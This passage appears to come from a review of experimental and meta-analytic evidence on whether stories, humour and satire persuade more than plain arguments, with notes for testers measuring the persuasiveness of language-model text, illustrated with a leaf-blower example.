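Many meta-analyses combine experiments on stories, but they make different comparisons. Braddock and Dillard (2016), in *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives on beliefs, attitudes, intentions*, compared people who encountered a story with control groups that did not. The correlation between encountering the story and agreeing with it was 0.17 for beliefs, 0.19 for attitudes, 0.17 for intentions and 0.23 for behaviour, though only five results concerned behaviour. With groups of equal size, a correlation *r* converts to a standardised effect by

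d = 2r / √(1 − r²)

so the figure for attitudes is d ≈ 0.39. Results on whether fiction differed from fact were mixed.

The newest meta-analysis, by Rahmani and colleagues, covers films, television, radio and podcasts. Across 63 comparisons of a story with either no message or an unrelated one, stories had an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations. The average effect on attitudes alone was 0.28.

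Neither result shows that stories are better than arguments. Measuring the effect of format requires an experiment that includes both. Some of a story's effect comes from telling people something they did not know, which a leaflet can also do. In the first leaf-blower example, a researcher who left out the plain argument would have correctly reported that the comic piece worked, but would not have learned that the argument worked better.

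There are far fewer such experiments. Oschatz and Marker found 14 that compared a single story with a non-story message and measured the effects immediately and later. Rahmani and colleagues found 14 comparisons in which the non-story message had equivalent content. An older meta-analysis of health messages, *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication*, combined 25 studies. The table lists all these estimates.

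| Meta-analysis | What the story was compared with | Average difference (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Braddock and Dillard | A control group without the story | 0.39 (attitudes) |
| Rahmani and colleagues | No message or an unrelated one | 0.24 (95% interval 0.14 to 0.33) |
| Rahmani and colleagues | A non-story message with equivalent content | 0.23 (−0.13 to 0.60) |
| Oschatz and Marker | A non-story message | 0.14 (0.05 to 0.24) |
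| *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication* | A non-story health message | about 0.13 |

The most precise direct comparisons suggest that stories have an advantage of about 0.14 standard deviations, or 3.5 points on a 0–100 scale with a standard deviation of 25. The difference is small but would matter to someone who wants to know whether stories make a model more persuasive.

Rahmani and colleagues' two estimates, 0.24 against nothing and 0.23 against an equivalent message, are almost the same. The likelier explanation is that the second estimate is very imprecise and comes from a different set of experiments, not that the equivalent messages persuaded hardly anyone. For the same reason, subtracting the average effect of arguments in one meta-analysis from the average effect of stories in another does not give the effect of format.

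Oschatz and Marker's estimate is more precise, but they did not require the story and the non-narrative message to contain the same information, so part of the 0.14 advantage may come from differences in content. The advantage was 0.17 for attitudes and 0.16 for intentions but only 0.02 for beliefs, which suggests that stories are no better than non-narrative messages at convincing people of facts.

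How persuasive a story appears also depends on what it is compared with. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence on beliefs, attitude*, a meta-analysis of health communication, compared stories with statistics. Statistics had the stronger effect on beliefs and attitudes, and stories had the stronger effect on intentions. Statistics may be more persuasive than the average leaflet. This fits the finding that models persuade best in conversation when they supply many facts. A tester who compares a story with a vague argument could make the story look more persuasive than it is.

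Printed stories are the closest precedent for text from a language model, but results for them conflict. In the older health meta-analysis, audio and video stories had a significant effect but printed ones did not. Oschatz and Marker found a larger immediate advantage for print (0.23) than for audio and video (0.08), though the difference could be due to chance.

### Changing the style but keeping the facts

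Researchers can make the comparison fairer by varying what a text says separately from how it says it. Banerjee and Momsen (2025), in *(Un-)scientifically Spun*, did this with 2,346 Americans and short texts about carbon dioxide emissions. The texts, all written by ChatGPT, stressed harm to the environment, stressed benefits or reached no conclusion, and each type came in a scientific and an unscientific version. Banerjee and Momsen checked that the two versions were about the same length and contained the same number of facts in the same order. They also tested pairs of texts on other people beforehand and chose the pairs that differed most in how scientific they seemed.

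Participants rated the harmfulness of current carbon dioxide levels from 0 to 100 before and after reading. These are the average changes:

| Content | Scientific style | Unscientific style |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | +5.3 | +6.6 |
| Inconclusive | +0.9 | +0.2 |
| Beneficial | −16.5 | −20.5 |

Content made far more difference than style. Switching from a text about harms to one about benefits changed the result by more than 20 points, while the largest difference between styles was 4 points and only approached statistical significance (p = 0.06). Style had its clearest effect among people who were initially less worried. The text about benefits lowered their concern by 15.0 points in the unscientific style and 9.6 in the scientific one (p = 0.03). Neither content nor style significantly affected how much work people did on a task that raised money for carbon offsets.

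Banerjee and Momsen use "narrative" to mean a short passage that ties facts together and leads to a conclusion. They compared two ways of explaining something, so their results don't show whether a story with characters and a plot persuades better than an argument. They also did not measure scrutiny, so the extra persuasion from the unscientific style could have come from easier reading, stronger wording or less checking by readers. A tester could still adapt their method by writing a story and an argument from the same list of facts and checking both texts in the same way. The story will usually need more words to include those facts, so it is harder to keep the lengths equal too.

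### Do readers check stories less?

Researchers often say that stories persuade by reducing counterarguing, but few have compared counterarguing against stories with counterarguing against other messages. In *Overcoming resistance through narratives*, Ratcliff and Sun found only nine experiments that made this comparison for any form of resistance, which reported 15 results in total. Stories met with less resistance than other messages, but the difference was small, about a quarter of a standard deviation.

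Even if readers of stories raise fewer objections, that may not be why they change their minds. Testing this requires a *mediation analysis*, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. Oschatz and Marker ran one with transportation as the step, since too few of their studies used the same measure of anything else. Only half of the 14 studies had measured any kind of involvement in the story or its characters. The calculation multiplies two links:

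- Reading a story instead of a non-story message went with more transportation (0.21).
- More transportation went with slightly more persuasion (0.05).

The effect through transportation is 0.21 × 0.05 ≈ 0.01, compared with 0.13 for everything else about the story. Transportation therefore accounted for less than a tenth of the stories' advantage, although Oschatz and Marker describe this as support for the theory because the 0.01 is statistically significant. The analysis had little statistical power, and the stories were only slightly more absorbing than the messages they were compared with, so more absorbing stories might give a different result. The analysis also did not test counterarguing, which would be a further step between transportation and belief.

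Much of the support for transportation comes from correlations among people who read the same story. A 2014 meta-analysis by van Laer and colleagues examined how transportation relates to readers' feelings, thoughts, attitudes and intentions, and Oschatz and Marker cite it as evidence that transportation is a robust mechanism. But such a correlation can appear even when the story persuades nobody.

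Suppose 200 people read the story about Marta and the leaf blower. Half already hate leaf blowers, and they find the story gripping. Their average support for a ban is 70 out of 100. The other half skim the story, and their average support is 40. Nobody changes their mind, yet the absorbed readers support the ban by 30 points more than the others.

Green and Brock anticipated this objection. They asked 50 students about their beliefs five to nine weeks before giving them the story, and found that earlier beliefs did not significantly predict absorption, while absorption did predict how much some of the beliefs changed. This only partly answers the objection, because with 50 people a correlation of 0.25 would not have reached significance. Green's 2004 study adds some support, since absorbed readers agreed more with the story whether or not they had prior experience of its themes.

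Prior beliefs are only one possible explanation. Someone who enjoys the writing or is in a generous mood may give high ratings to everything. It may also be that scrutiny reduces transportation, rather than transportation reducing scrutiny. Green and Appel note that when a story contradicts a reader's own experience, the reader may turn critical and stop being absorbed. If so, Green and Brock's less absorbed readers circled more false notes because those notes had spoiled the story for them.

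A better test compares strong and weak reasons, as in the second leaf-blower example, where the comic format made a weak case more persuasive and a strong one less so. *Strategic Storytelling* reports three experiments on reduced counterarguing and finds that putting facts into a story can make them more or less persuasive. This is hard to explain if stories always make their contents more persuasive. An average advantage of 0.14 may therefore include cases where the story made the facts less persuasive.

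### Effects that grow with time

The most worrying claim about fiction is that its influence grows after people finish reading. If this sleeper effect exists, a test that ends right after reading would underestimate the danger. Oschatz and Marker trace the idea to Appel and Richter (2007), who found that false claims in a fictional story affected readers' beliefs more after a delay than immediately.

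There are plausible reasons for this. Absorbed readers may keep thinking about the characters and notice related information in the following days. They may also remember a claim but forget that it came from fiction. When Green and Brock's readers misremembered the label on a story, they most often thought an invented story was true. The elaboration likelihood model suggests the opposite, because attitudes formed with little thought should fade sooner.

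Later evidence mostly does not show that the persuasive advantage of stories grows over time. In Oschatz and Marker's 14 studies, stories were more persuasive than non-story messages by 0.14 standard deviations immediately and by 0.16 at later measurements, up to 180 days afterwards. The difference between the two figures is not statistically significant. Oschatz and Marker conclude that the advantage persists because the effects of both kinds of message fade at the same rate.

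One of their own results weakens that conclusion. The advantage was about 0.002 standard deviations smaller for each additional day before measurement. Oschatz and Marker describe this as close to zero, but over 60 days it adds up to 0.12, which is most of the advantage. The estimate comes from comparing different studies, so it may reflect their topics or participants as much as the passage of time.

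Stories can also keep a stable advantage over arguments while their effect on beliefs shrinks, because the effects of both can fade together. Rahmani and colleagues found that the effect of stories, compared with no message or an unrelated one, averaged 0.27 immediately and 0.20 after delays of a week to two years, again without a significant difference. These averages come from different experiments, and studies that follow the same audience over time are more informative. In almost all of those that measured both short- and long-term effects, the effect declined, although some stories still had a detectable influence more than a year later.

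## What experiments show about jokes and scrutiny

Humour is a harder case than stories because everyone can see that a joke is a joke. Laughing seems to make readers raise fewer objections, but it also seems to make some decide that the writer isn't serious. In several experiments, people argued less against comic messages. On average, though, humour makes a message only slightly more persuasive, and there is little evidence that it does so by reducing objections. Humans wrote nearly all the jokes in this research, as they did the stories.

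### One joke, seven possible effects

One of the earlier leaf-blower examples was the joke "My neighbour's leaf blower is a marvel: it turns one man's leaves into forty people's problem." It could open a comic piece that also gives reasons for a ban, such as the early-morning noise and the fact that a rake does the same job. The table shows how the joke might affect a reader, compared with a plain argument that gives the same reasons.

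| Possible effect | What happens to the reader | Objections | Support for the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Finishes a piece they would otherwise have skimmed | More if the reasons are weak | Higher if the reasons are strong, lower if they are weak |
| Liking | Warms to the writer | Fewer | A little higher, whatever the reasons |
| Used-up effort | Is busy working out how leaves become forty people's problem | Fewer | Higher if the reasons are weak, lower if they are strong |
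| No wish to argue | Could object that the noise lasts only ten minutes, but is enjoying the piece | Fewer | Higher, mainly if the reasons are weak |
| Distraction from the claim | Remembers the neighbour and forgets the ban | Fewer | Lower |
| Trivialisation | Comes to see the noise as something to laugh about | About the same | Lower |
| Message discounting | Decides that it's only a joke | Fewer | Lower at first, perhaps higher later |

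Five of the seven effects lead to fewer objections, but they should affect support for the ban differently. A reader who discounts the piece has no reason to argue with it, so a lack of objections can mean that the joke has failed. A tester who only counts objections could mistake this reader for one with lowered defences.

The idea that jokes use up mental effort comes from *incongruity theory*. A chapter on political humour in *The Oxford Handbook of Political Communication* explains that a joke first suggests one meaning and then brings in another that doesn't fit. In the joke that uses "marvel", the word sounds like praise until the second half of the sentence, when the reader has to reinterpret it. The effort of resolving the joke may leave the reader with less capacity to judge the argument.

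The chapter also explains why it matters whether an amused reader is unable or unwilling to argue. Unwilling readers have chosen to play along and can stop, so a warning that a comic piece comes from a campaign group might restore their objections. The warning might do much less for readers who are unable to argue, because they can't simply choose to start objecting.

### Careful reading without much criticism

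Nabi, Moyer-Gusé and Byrne (2007) measured several of these effects together. In their first study, 212 undergraduates each read one of four monologues by Bill Maher, an American political comedian. When the monologue was funnier, the students tended to like Maher more, process the text more closely and argue against it less, but also to discount it more.

These are mostly correlations, so they could partly reflect what students already thought of Maher. The correlations changed little when the researchers adjusted for age, gender, strength of attitude and how much the issue mattered to the student. Adding initial attitudes to the models did not alter the pattern either.

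The second study manipulated the humour. The researchers took a routine by the comedian Chris Rock that criticised the role of the market in medical research, and wrote more and less funny versions. They attributed each version to Rock for some readers and not for others, which made four conditions for 204 undergraduates. The results largely matched those of the first study:

- Students discounted the funny versions more than the serious ones.
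- They processed both kinds to a similar depth.
- Recall was about 62% for the funny versions and 39% for the serious ones.
- The funny versions were no more persuasive straight afterwards.

These results make simple distraction an unlikely explanation, since distracted readers should remember less. Nabi and her co-authors suggest that people process humorous messages carefully but not critically, while dismissing them as irrelevant to their opinions. If so, someone may follow every step of the case against leaf blowers and remember it well without asking whether it is true.

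The experiment had about 51 students per version, too few to rule out a modest effect of format. A difference between two versions would have to be at least about 0.4 standard deviations to be statistically significant, unless adjusting for earlier attitudes made the comparison more precise. Stories' average advantage over non-story messages is much smaller, about 0.14.

The researchers also had trouble writing serious versions of political comedy. In one monologue, Maher argues that gun policy should be based on the guns that existed in the Founding Fathers' time, so Americans should have the right to carry muskets. Stated seriously, the proposal sounds ludicrous, and readers would judge the argument weak. Replacing it with ordinary arguments for gun control would change the content. Testers who need a plain version of a joke face the same problem whenever the absurdity is part of the reasoning.

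### Unable or unwilling to argue

In 2008 Dannagal Young studied jokes from late-night television and proposed that working out a joke uses up the mental effort needed for scrutiny, which is called *resource allocation*. Nabi and her co-authors had earlier emphasised discounting, which reduces people's motive to weigh an argument. The Handbook chapter cites both studies as evidence that humour reduces counterarguing, but says the mechanism is still unclear.

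LaMarre, Landreville, Young and colleagues (2014) tried to measure the two mechanisms separately in *Humor Works in Funny Ways*. They expected gentle, playful satire to make people discount the message, and harsh, indignant satire to make the arguments hard to think about.

Their first experiment used cartoons about American health insurance, with 94 students in the analysis. The gentle cartoon starred superhero animals such as Co-pay Cobra and Denial Crocodile. The crocodile tells a boy with a broken leg that he can't have an X-ray because the leg was already broken when the animals arrived. In the harsh cartoon, stick figures attacked insurers and argued for universal healthcare. The second experiment showed 168 people television clips about the 2012 Supreme Court ruling that upheld President Obama's health law. The control groups watched comedy with no political content.

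Participants rated how far they agreed with statements about the video, from 1 to 5:

| Experiment and measure | Gentle satire | Harsh satire | Non-political comedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: The message was only a joke | 3.97 | 3.52 | 1.72 |
| 1: The arguments were hard to think about | 3.54 | 4.07 | 2.82 |
| 1: I was looking for flaws | 3.37 | 2.67 | 3.62 |
| 2: The message was only a joke | 3.03 | 2.73 | 3.43 |
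| 2: The arguments were hard to think about | 2.28 | 3.64 | 2.75 |
| 2: I was looking for flaws | 3.16 | 2.10 | 2.39 |

In both experiments, people discounted the gentle satire more and found it harder to think about the arguments in the harsh satire. They also looked for fewer flaws in the harsh satire, although in the first experiment the difference was just short of significant (p = 0.07). This suggests that people scrutinize a message less when they are unable to argue with it than when they are unwilling to.

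But neither experiment included a serious version of the same arguments. The control groups saw no political arguments, so their answers about looking for flaws are hard to interpret. The experiments compared two kinds of satire, so they can't show whether people scrutinise a humorous argument less than a serious one.

The harsh cartoon may not have been a joke. It made people angry (4.27 out of 5) more than it made them laugh (2.43), and LaMarre and colleagues concede that viewers could have taken it for an illustrated argument. People may have looked for fewer flaws because they were angry with the insurers. The study also measured scrutiny with one self-report question, and someone who finds an argument obviously right will also report looking for few flaws.

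Strick, Holland and colleagues (2012), in *Those who laugh are defenseless*, separated the ingredients of humour more directly, varying distraction and pleasant feeling independently in three advertising experiments. They found that humour stops people from forming negative associations with a brand when they resist its advertising. According to the British Psychological Society, the researchers consider their main contribution to be showing when and why humour is preferable to other pleasant material or to neutral distraction. If the distraction is too strong, people fail to remember the brand. For the leaf-blower joke, the equivalent would be an audience that remembers the forty people but not what the writer wanted banned.

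This is better evidence that humour can weaken resistance, but it concerns associations with a brand rather than beliefs about a policy. A person can have no bad feelings about a campaign group and still disagree with it.

### How much more humour persuades

Walter, Cody and colleagues (2018), in *A Priest, a Rabbi, and a Minister Walk into a Bar*, combined 89 studies of humour and persuasion. They report correlations, which the formula used for stories converts to approximate standardised effects:

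| Outcome | Correlation (r) | Approximate standardised effect (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion overall | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| Knowledge | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Attitudes | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Intentions | 0.09 | 0.18 |

Humour's effect on attitudes equals about 6 points on a 0–100 scale with a standard deviation of 25. Its effect on knowledge is roughly twice as large, which fits the high recall in the Chris Rock study.

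This 0.24 is not comparable with the 0.14 for stories, because the two figures come from different experiments. *The Effects of Humor in the Media*, Miczo and Zhao's review of 47 articles, found that most humour experiments compared one humorous piece with one non-humorous piece without manipulating the humour itself, so something other than the jokes may explain the funny piece's advantage.

Walter and colleagues found that humour related to the message works better on people who are highly involved in the issue, as the elaboration likelihood model would predict. The line about forty people contains a reason for the ban, which is that one person's convenience disturbs everyone nearby. A joke about the neighbour's hat would contain no such reason, so someone who cares about noise would have little to think about.

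Persuasion also depends on how funny the message is. It rises as the message gets funnier, up to a point, and then falls. The jokes in a very funny piece may distract readers from its claim, or readers may discount it more. A comparison between a plain argument and a single comic version could therefore find a gain, a loss or no difference, depending on how funny that version is.

Eisend's 2009 meta-analysis of humour in advertising combined 369 correlations and found that attitudes to the brand improved steadily with funniness, with no sign of a peak. Eisend takes this as support for an explanation based on feeling, in which people's amusement makes them like the product more. Humour also increased attention, good mood, liking of the advertisement and intention to buy, but it lowered the credibility of the source. It improved liking of the advertisement twice as much as attitudes to the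 brand, so a test could badly overstate how much a comic text persuaded readers if it measures their opinion of the text instead of their opinion of the issue.

Eisend found no evidence that humour affects positive or negative thoughts. Negative thoughts about an advertisement are close to counterarguments, so this result conflicts with the claim that humour suppresses objections. The results may differ because few people argue with an advertisement for soap, which leaves humour few objections to suppress, while a monologue about gun policy gives readers much more to disagree with. Even so, evidence that political comedy reduces counterarguing should not be extended to humour in general.

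Averages can also hide differences between audiences. The University of Miami's *Understanding the many uses of humor* (2026) describes a two-part study by communication researcher Nick Carcioppolo and four graduate students, who used surveys and experiments to sort people by how receptive they are to humorous messages. Some groups were much better targets for humour than others, so an average effect near zero could combine people whom the jokes persuaded with people they put off.

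### Jokes that make a problem seem small

Humour has an extra disadvantage when the aim is to convince people that something is a serious problem. In *Using Humor to "Sell" Good Life Choices*, Schiro (2016) studied humour in social advertising, which tries to get people to behave more safely or generously. Some of the advertisements discouraged texting while driving and showed a tombstone with either humorous or serious wording.

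In all four studies, humour trivialised the message. This happened even when the advertisement tried to be funny and failed, so weak jokes may be worse than none. Funnier advertisements did better because people liked them more and found advertisements more persuasive when they liked them. People could like a very funny advertisement enough to make up for its trivialising the message. Schiro concludes that humour may be worthwhile because it could reach more people, but does not claim that it persuades each person better.

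A reader who discounts the leaf-blower piece thinks the writer isn't serious, so support for a ban should stay about where it was. Trivialisation could push support below that of the control group, because a reader may accept that the writer wants a ban, and even that a blower wakes forty people, but now feel that the noise is a comic nuisance that needs no law.

Schiro's findings fit an old strategy for winning arguments: making the other side's worry look silly. Trivialising the problem would help someone who wanted to weaken support for a leaf-blower ban. An evaluation that tests only jokes meant to make people take a problem seriously would miss this use of humour. Testing jokes on both sides of an issue would show whether humour is better at lowering concern than raising it.

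Jokes can also make people doubt the claims around them. *The impression management benefits of humorous self-disclosures* (2020) examined what happens when people add a joke to something they reveal about themselves, such as admitting to being bad at maths and adding, "Geometry is where I draw the line." Listeners were less likely to believe the admission when it came with a joke. According to the paper, listeners take the joke as a sign that the speaker has switched from informing them to amusing them, so they doubt nearby statements as well as the joke itself.

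Losing credibility by joking helps someone with an embarrassing admission but harms someone with a case to make. In the comic piece about leaf blowers, readers might doubt an accurate decibel figure because it follows a punchline. The experiments concern personal statements, so the effect on political facts could be smaller. The results are consistent with Eisend's finding that humour lowers the credibility of the source.

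### Does the joke wear off before the argument?

The usual explanation of a sleeper effect in humour, where a joke's influence appears later, is that readers take in the argument but at first dismiss it because it came from a comedian. After a week they may still remember that one man's convenience keeps forty people awake, but no longer connect this thought with a joke. They have lost their reason for dismissing it, so support for the ban rises.

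Nabi and her co-authors tested for a sleeper effect, a delayed increase in persuasion, by measuring attitudes again after one week. The comedy transcript had not been more persuasive at first, but it showed the effect at the second measurement. The sleeper effect explanation requires both close processing and heavier discounting, and the same study found both.

A comic piece has a sleeper effect if its influence grows over time, for example from 1 point straight after reading to 3 points a week later. If it stays at 1 point while the plain argument falls from 5 to 1, the comic piece has caught up without gaining influence. To distinguish the two cases cleanly, a study has to include a group that reads nothing about the issue and measure it both times. All 204 students in the Chris Rock study read some version of the message, so the study had no such group.

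A meta-analysis by Walter and colleagues found no support for the humour sleeper effect. This outweighs the one-week result in favour of the effect, which came from about 50 students per version. But the effect might occur only when a message contains good arguments and the audience heavily discounts them, and averaging over many kinds of humour could hide that. A delayed measurement is still worth including, because without one a tester would record a discounted joke as harmless even if it persuaded people later.

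### Do fewer objections lead to more agreement?

The best-supported part of the claim that jokes lower scrutiny is that people can follow political comedy closely while criticising it less. It is unclear whether they are unable or unwilling to object, and the advertising research did not find fewer negative thoughts. The evidence is weakest that raising fewer objections leads people to agree more.

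LaMarre and colleagues looked at this step in two ways, with conflicting results. Among individuals, people who looked for more flaws agreed less. Each extra point on the five-point flaw-seeking scale went with 0.22 points less support for healthcare reform in the first experiment, and 0.21 points less agreement with the Supreme Court in the second. But the disagreement may have caused the flaw-seeking, since people who dislike a policy have more reason to look for flaws in the case for it. The researchers adjusted for political ideology, but people with the same ideology can still disagree about health insurance.

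Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids that problem. In the second experiment, viewers of the harsh satire looked for the fewest flaws (2.10), but their average support for the health law (2.99) was about the same as the control group's (3.06). Viewers of the gentle satire looked for the most flaws (3.16) and supported the law most (3.40). The groups did not differ significantly in their agreement with the Court's decision. If less scrutiny were enough to persuade people, support should have been highest among viewers of the harsh satire. Some of them may have misread its irony, which is more of a problem for satire than for jokes in general.

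The Handbook chapter likewise finds no strong and consistent evidence that humour persuades, despite its effect on scrutiny. It suggests that whatever interrupts counterarguing might also interrupt other kinds of thinking. Distraction, for example, also interrupts favourable thoughts about strong arguments.

To test whether jokes protect bad reasons from criticism, experiments can vary the quality of the reasons. In 1999, Cline and Kellaris varied both humour and argument strength in print advertisements, and made a case for using weaker arguments with humour. We would expect this result if jokes do protect bad reasons, though it comes from selling products, where the reader has little at stake.

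Jokes may also be better at changing impressions of people than at winning arguments about policy. The Handbook chapter describes a 2004 study by Young in which late-night comedy led viewers to rate political candidates more negatively on the personality traits that comedians mocked most. The effect was strongest among people who knew little about politics. A joke that a candidate is dim contains no argument to scrutinise, so its influence may not depend on lowered scrutiny.

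## What experiments show about satire

Satire adds a target and a judgement to a joke, and the audience usually has to infer both. People can therefore enjoy satire and come away with the opposite point, which rarely happens with ordinary jokes. Most experiments concern satirical news, such as *The Daily Show* on television or *The Onion* online. On average, satirical news seems to be only slightly more persuasive than serious news, if at all, but that average combines several different effects.

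### What the reader has to work out

One earlier leaf-blower example was the headline "Council Praises Leaf Blowers for Waking Residents in Time to Hear the Other Leaf Blowers." The target is a council that tolerates the noise, and the judgement is that this is foolish. The headline states neither, so readers have to notice that nobody would praise leaf blowers for this and infer what the writer really thinks.

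Some readers will take the headline literally. Others will recognize the satire but think it mocks residents who complain about everything. Still others will get the point but discount it as only a joke. A tester who asks only whether people support a ban can't tell these readers apart.

### The same laugh, the opposite point

On *The Colbert Report*, the comedian Stephen Colbert played a conservative pundit and rarely broke character. In a 2007 interview about global warming, he asked what was wrong with the ice melting, since Greenland might now actually turn green. Viewers can find this funny for different reasons. A viewer who worries about the climate hears a parody of a complacent sceptic. A sceptical viewer could hear a good point at the activists' expense, because the conservative radio host Rush Limbaugh made much the same argument in earnest.

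LaMarre, Landreville and Beam (2009), in *The Irony of Satire*, tested whether people's politics affect how they interpret Colbert. They showed 332 students a three-minute clip in which he interviews Amy Goodman, a liberal broadcaster, about journalists who travel with American troops in Iraq. In it, he says that conservatives are right and liberals are wrong. The more conservative students were, the more likely they were to think that he was only pretending to joke and meant what he said, and that he disliked liberalism. Conservative and liberal students found him about equally funny.

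Politics was only one influence on whether students thought Colbert was sincere in the clip, explaining an extra 6% of the variation. Women were more likely than men to think he was sincere, and the difference was as large as that between students about four points apart on the seven-point political scale. Unfamiliarity with the show can't be the main explanation, since about 95% of the students watched it at least sometimes.

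LaMarre told WNYC Studios that the press had widely misinterpreted the result. Conservatives understood that the show was satire and that Colbert was parodying a conservative, but they believed his real target was liberal thinking. A tester who asks only "Was this satire?" would therefore miss the misreading. To detect it, the tester would need to ask whom the writer was mocking or what the writer really thinks.

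Vidmar and Rokeach found something similar in 1974 with *All in the Family*, an American sitcom that made fun of a bigot called Archie Bunker. According to The New Republic, more and less prejudiced viewers found the programme equally funny, but the more prejudiced were more likely to admire Archie.

The Colbert study had no control group, so it shows how people interpret satire but not whether satire changes their minds. Students' opinions of the journalists' arrangement with the army tended to match the opinion they attributed to Colbert. LaMarre and colleagues suggest that misperceiving Colbert's views can shape people's opinions and polarise the audience. But the students may have just assumed that Colbert agreed with them.

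### Taking satire literally

Poulsen, Bond and Garrett (2023), in *Comparing beliefs in falsehoods based on satiric and non-satiric news*, studied the simpler mistake of believing satire's literal words. Over six months in 2019, they asked Americans about 120 false political claims from stories that had spread widely on Facebook. Of these claims, 48 came from satirical articles. The analysis covered 480 Democrats and Republicans.

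On average, 7% of participants called a claim from satire "definitely true", compared with 9% for other falsehoods. Some of them probably chose that answer to support their party, not because they believed the claim. In a similar survey, about 4% called false statements that the researchers had invented "definitely true". But up to 16% of all participants believed individual satirical claims, and about 20% of Republicans believed a remark that the satirical site *The Babylon Bee* had made up and attributed to a Democratic congresswoman.

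Participants saw a plain sentence summarising each claim, not the satirical article. The survey therefore doesn't show that satire caused the beliefs, since people may have seen the claim elsewhere or simply found it plausible when they read it. It does show that people can believe a satirical claim when it appears without its context. Written satire, which is what a language model would normally produce, is also easier to misread than television satire because it has no studio laughter to mark the punchlines.

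### What the meta-analyses found

*How satirical news impacts affective responses, learning, and persuasion* (Burgers and Brugman, 2022) combined 70 studies of satirical news, with a total of 22,969 participants. It compared satire with control messages that contained no relevant information and with regular news that had similar content.

- **Learning:** People learned more from satire than from the control messages, but no more than from regular news.
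- **Reactions:** Satire produced more positive feelings than regular news, and people discounted it more.
- **Persuasion:** There was only limited evidence that satire persuades overall. The effect was similar against both comparison groups.

*From Punchlines to Punches*, a 2023 meta-analysis of 33 studies with 7,469 participants, compared the persuasive effects of light-hearted and acerbic political satire. It, too, reports no general advantage for political satire.

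In the studies that Burgers and Brugman combined, satire was more persuasive on television than online or in print, among students than among the general public, and among Republicans than among other voters. It was also more persuasive when it attacked people or organisations. A written satire about a policy, tested on the general public, has most of the features associated with weaker effects. But these are comparisons between studies, so television's advantage, for instance, may partly reflect the topics that television satirists choose.

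### The same criticism with and without the joke

Satirical and regular news usually differ in more than humour. Droog and Burgers (2024), in *The underlying mechanisms of the persuasiveness of different types of satirical news*, kept the criticism the same and changed only whether it came as a joke. In six experiments, 3,139 American participants read short invented transcripts about climate change, student debt or Brexit.

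Each transcript introduced the issue and ended with a critical remark. In the plain version about student debt, many borrowers will still be paying well into middle age. One comic version has them still paying after a thousand years in heaven. Another compares the debt to herpes, because almost everybody has it and you eventually have to tell your partner about it. Participants then rated how much they agreed that the issue was a problem, on a scale from 0 to 100.

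The researchers ran two experiments on each issue, using the same texts but new participants in the second. The table shows how much more people agreed after a comic version than after a plain one, calculated from the published averages.

| Issue | First experiment (pp) | Second experiment (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | +4.5 | +0.1 |
| Student debt | +1.7 | +1.6 |
| Brexit | −1.5 | −2.4 |

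Weighting the six results by their precision gives an average format effect of about +0.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly −1 to +2. The 4.5-point gain on climate change nearly disappeared in the second experiment, so a tester with only the first result might have reported an effect that wasn't there.

Four of the experiments attributed the plain remark to Trevor Noah, then host of *The Daily Show*, for some participants and to the NBC newsreader Lester Holt for others. In the experiment that measured how much people discounted the Brexit text, they discounted it more when it was attributed to Noah (2.79 against 2.24 on a seven-point scale). The difference was smaller and not significant for student debt. So a comedian's name can make people take a text less seriously even when it contains no jokes.

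### Reactions that pull in opposite directions

Droog and Burgers think the average effect is close to zero because humour sets off reactions that cancel each other out. The first three experiments measured discounting and the last three measured emotions. All six also measured how funny participants found the text.

| Reaction | How humour changed it (correlation) | Estimated effect on agreement through this reaction |
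|---|---|---|
| Finding the text funny, first three experiments | +0.67 | +0.23 |
| Discounting it as a joke | +0.44 | −0.15 |
| Finding the text funny, last three experiments | +0.60 | +0.16 |
| Anger | −0.16 | +0.06 |
| Worry | −0.12 | −0.18 |
| Happiness | +0.21 | +0.03 (not significant) |

In the first three experiments, the gain from finding the text funny (+0.23) roughly offset the loss from discounting (−0.15) and a remaining direct effect of −0.06. In the last three, people who read the jokes felt less angry and less worried. Lower anger went with more agreement, but lower worry went with less agreement. The direction of the worry effect is plausible, since someone who has stopped worrying about student debt has less reason to call it a problem. But its size (−0.18) looks too large, because humour reduced worry only slightly.

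The comic texts were no harder to think about than the plain ones, which counts against the idea that working out a joke uses up the effort needed for scrutiny. But these were one-line jokes, and a long ironic piece might take more effort to understand.

It is less certain that opposing effects cancel out than that the average effect is near zero. The researchers randomly assigned the texts but not the reactions, so earlier opinions could explain these links, as they could with absorption in stories. Someone who already thinks student debt is a serious problem may find a joke about it funnier and be less willing to dismiss it.

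Other experiments also find opposing reactions, but not always the same ones. In *Cognitive, Emotional and Excitative Responses to Satirical News*, 72 people in a Dutch laboratory watched either satirical or regular television reports on three policies. Satire made people happier but less hopeful, and these reactions had opposite effects on agreement. It also made them more worried than regular news did, whereas the jokes in the American experiments made people less worried than plain criticism. The two results are compatible, because satirical reports may contain more criticism than regular news, while a joke softens criticism that is already there.

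Satire may also both reduce and increase counterarguing. Boukes and colleagues (2015), in *At odds*, found that young adults were more absorbed in satirical items than in regular news, compared with older people. Absorption reduced counterarguing, which worsened their opinion of the target. But the funnier people found the satire, the less seriously they took it and the more they counterargued. These effects could cancel out, so a tester who finds no average change in counterarguing can't conclude that satire has no effect on it.

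### How the control group changes the answer

Brugman, Burgers and Beukeboom (2025), in *More engagement equals more persuasion?*, used two control groups in one experiment with 679 American and 675 Dutch participants. The satirical article, adapted from *The Onion*, suggested that McDonald's was advertising healthier food to increase its profits. One control group read a regular news article about the same campaign without the criticism. The other read about Adidas adding more sustainable clothing to its range. Everyone then rated their distrust of McDonald's in general and of its commitment to healthy choices.

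| Measure and country | Satire compared with the Adidas article | Satire compared with regular news about McDonald's |
|---|---|---|
| General distrust, US | No clear difference (p = 0.10) | More distrust (p < 0.001) |
| General distrust, Netherlands | No clear difference (p = 0.49) | More distrust (p = 0.01) |
| Distrust of its commitment, US | No clear difference (p = 1.00) | More distrust (p < 0.001) |
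| Distrust of its commitment, Netherlands | No clear difference (p = 0.84) | More distrust (p < 0.001) |

The researchers would have concluded that satire persuades if they had used only the McDonald's article as a control, but they would have found no evidence that it does if they had used only the Adidas article.

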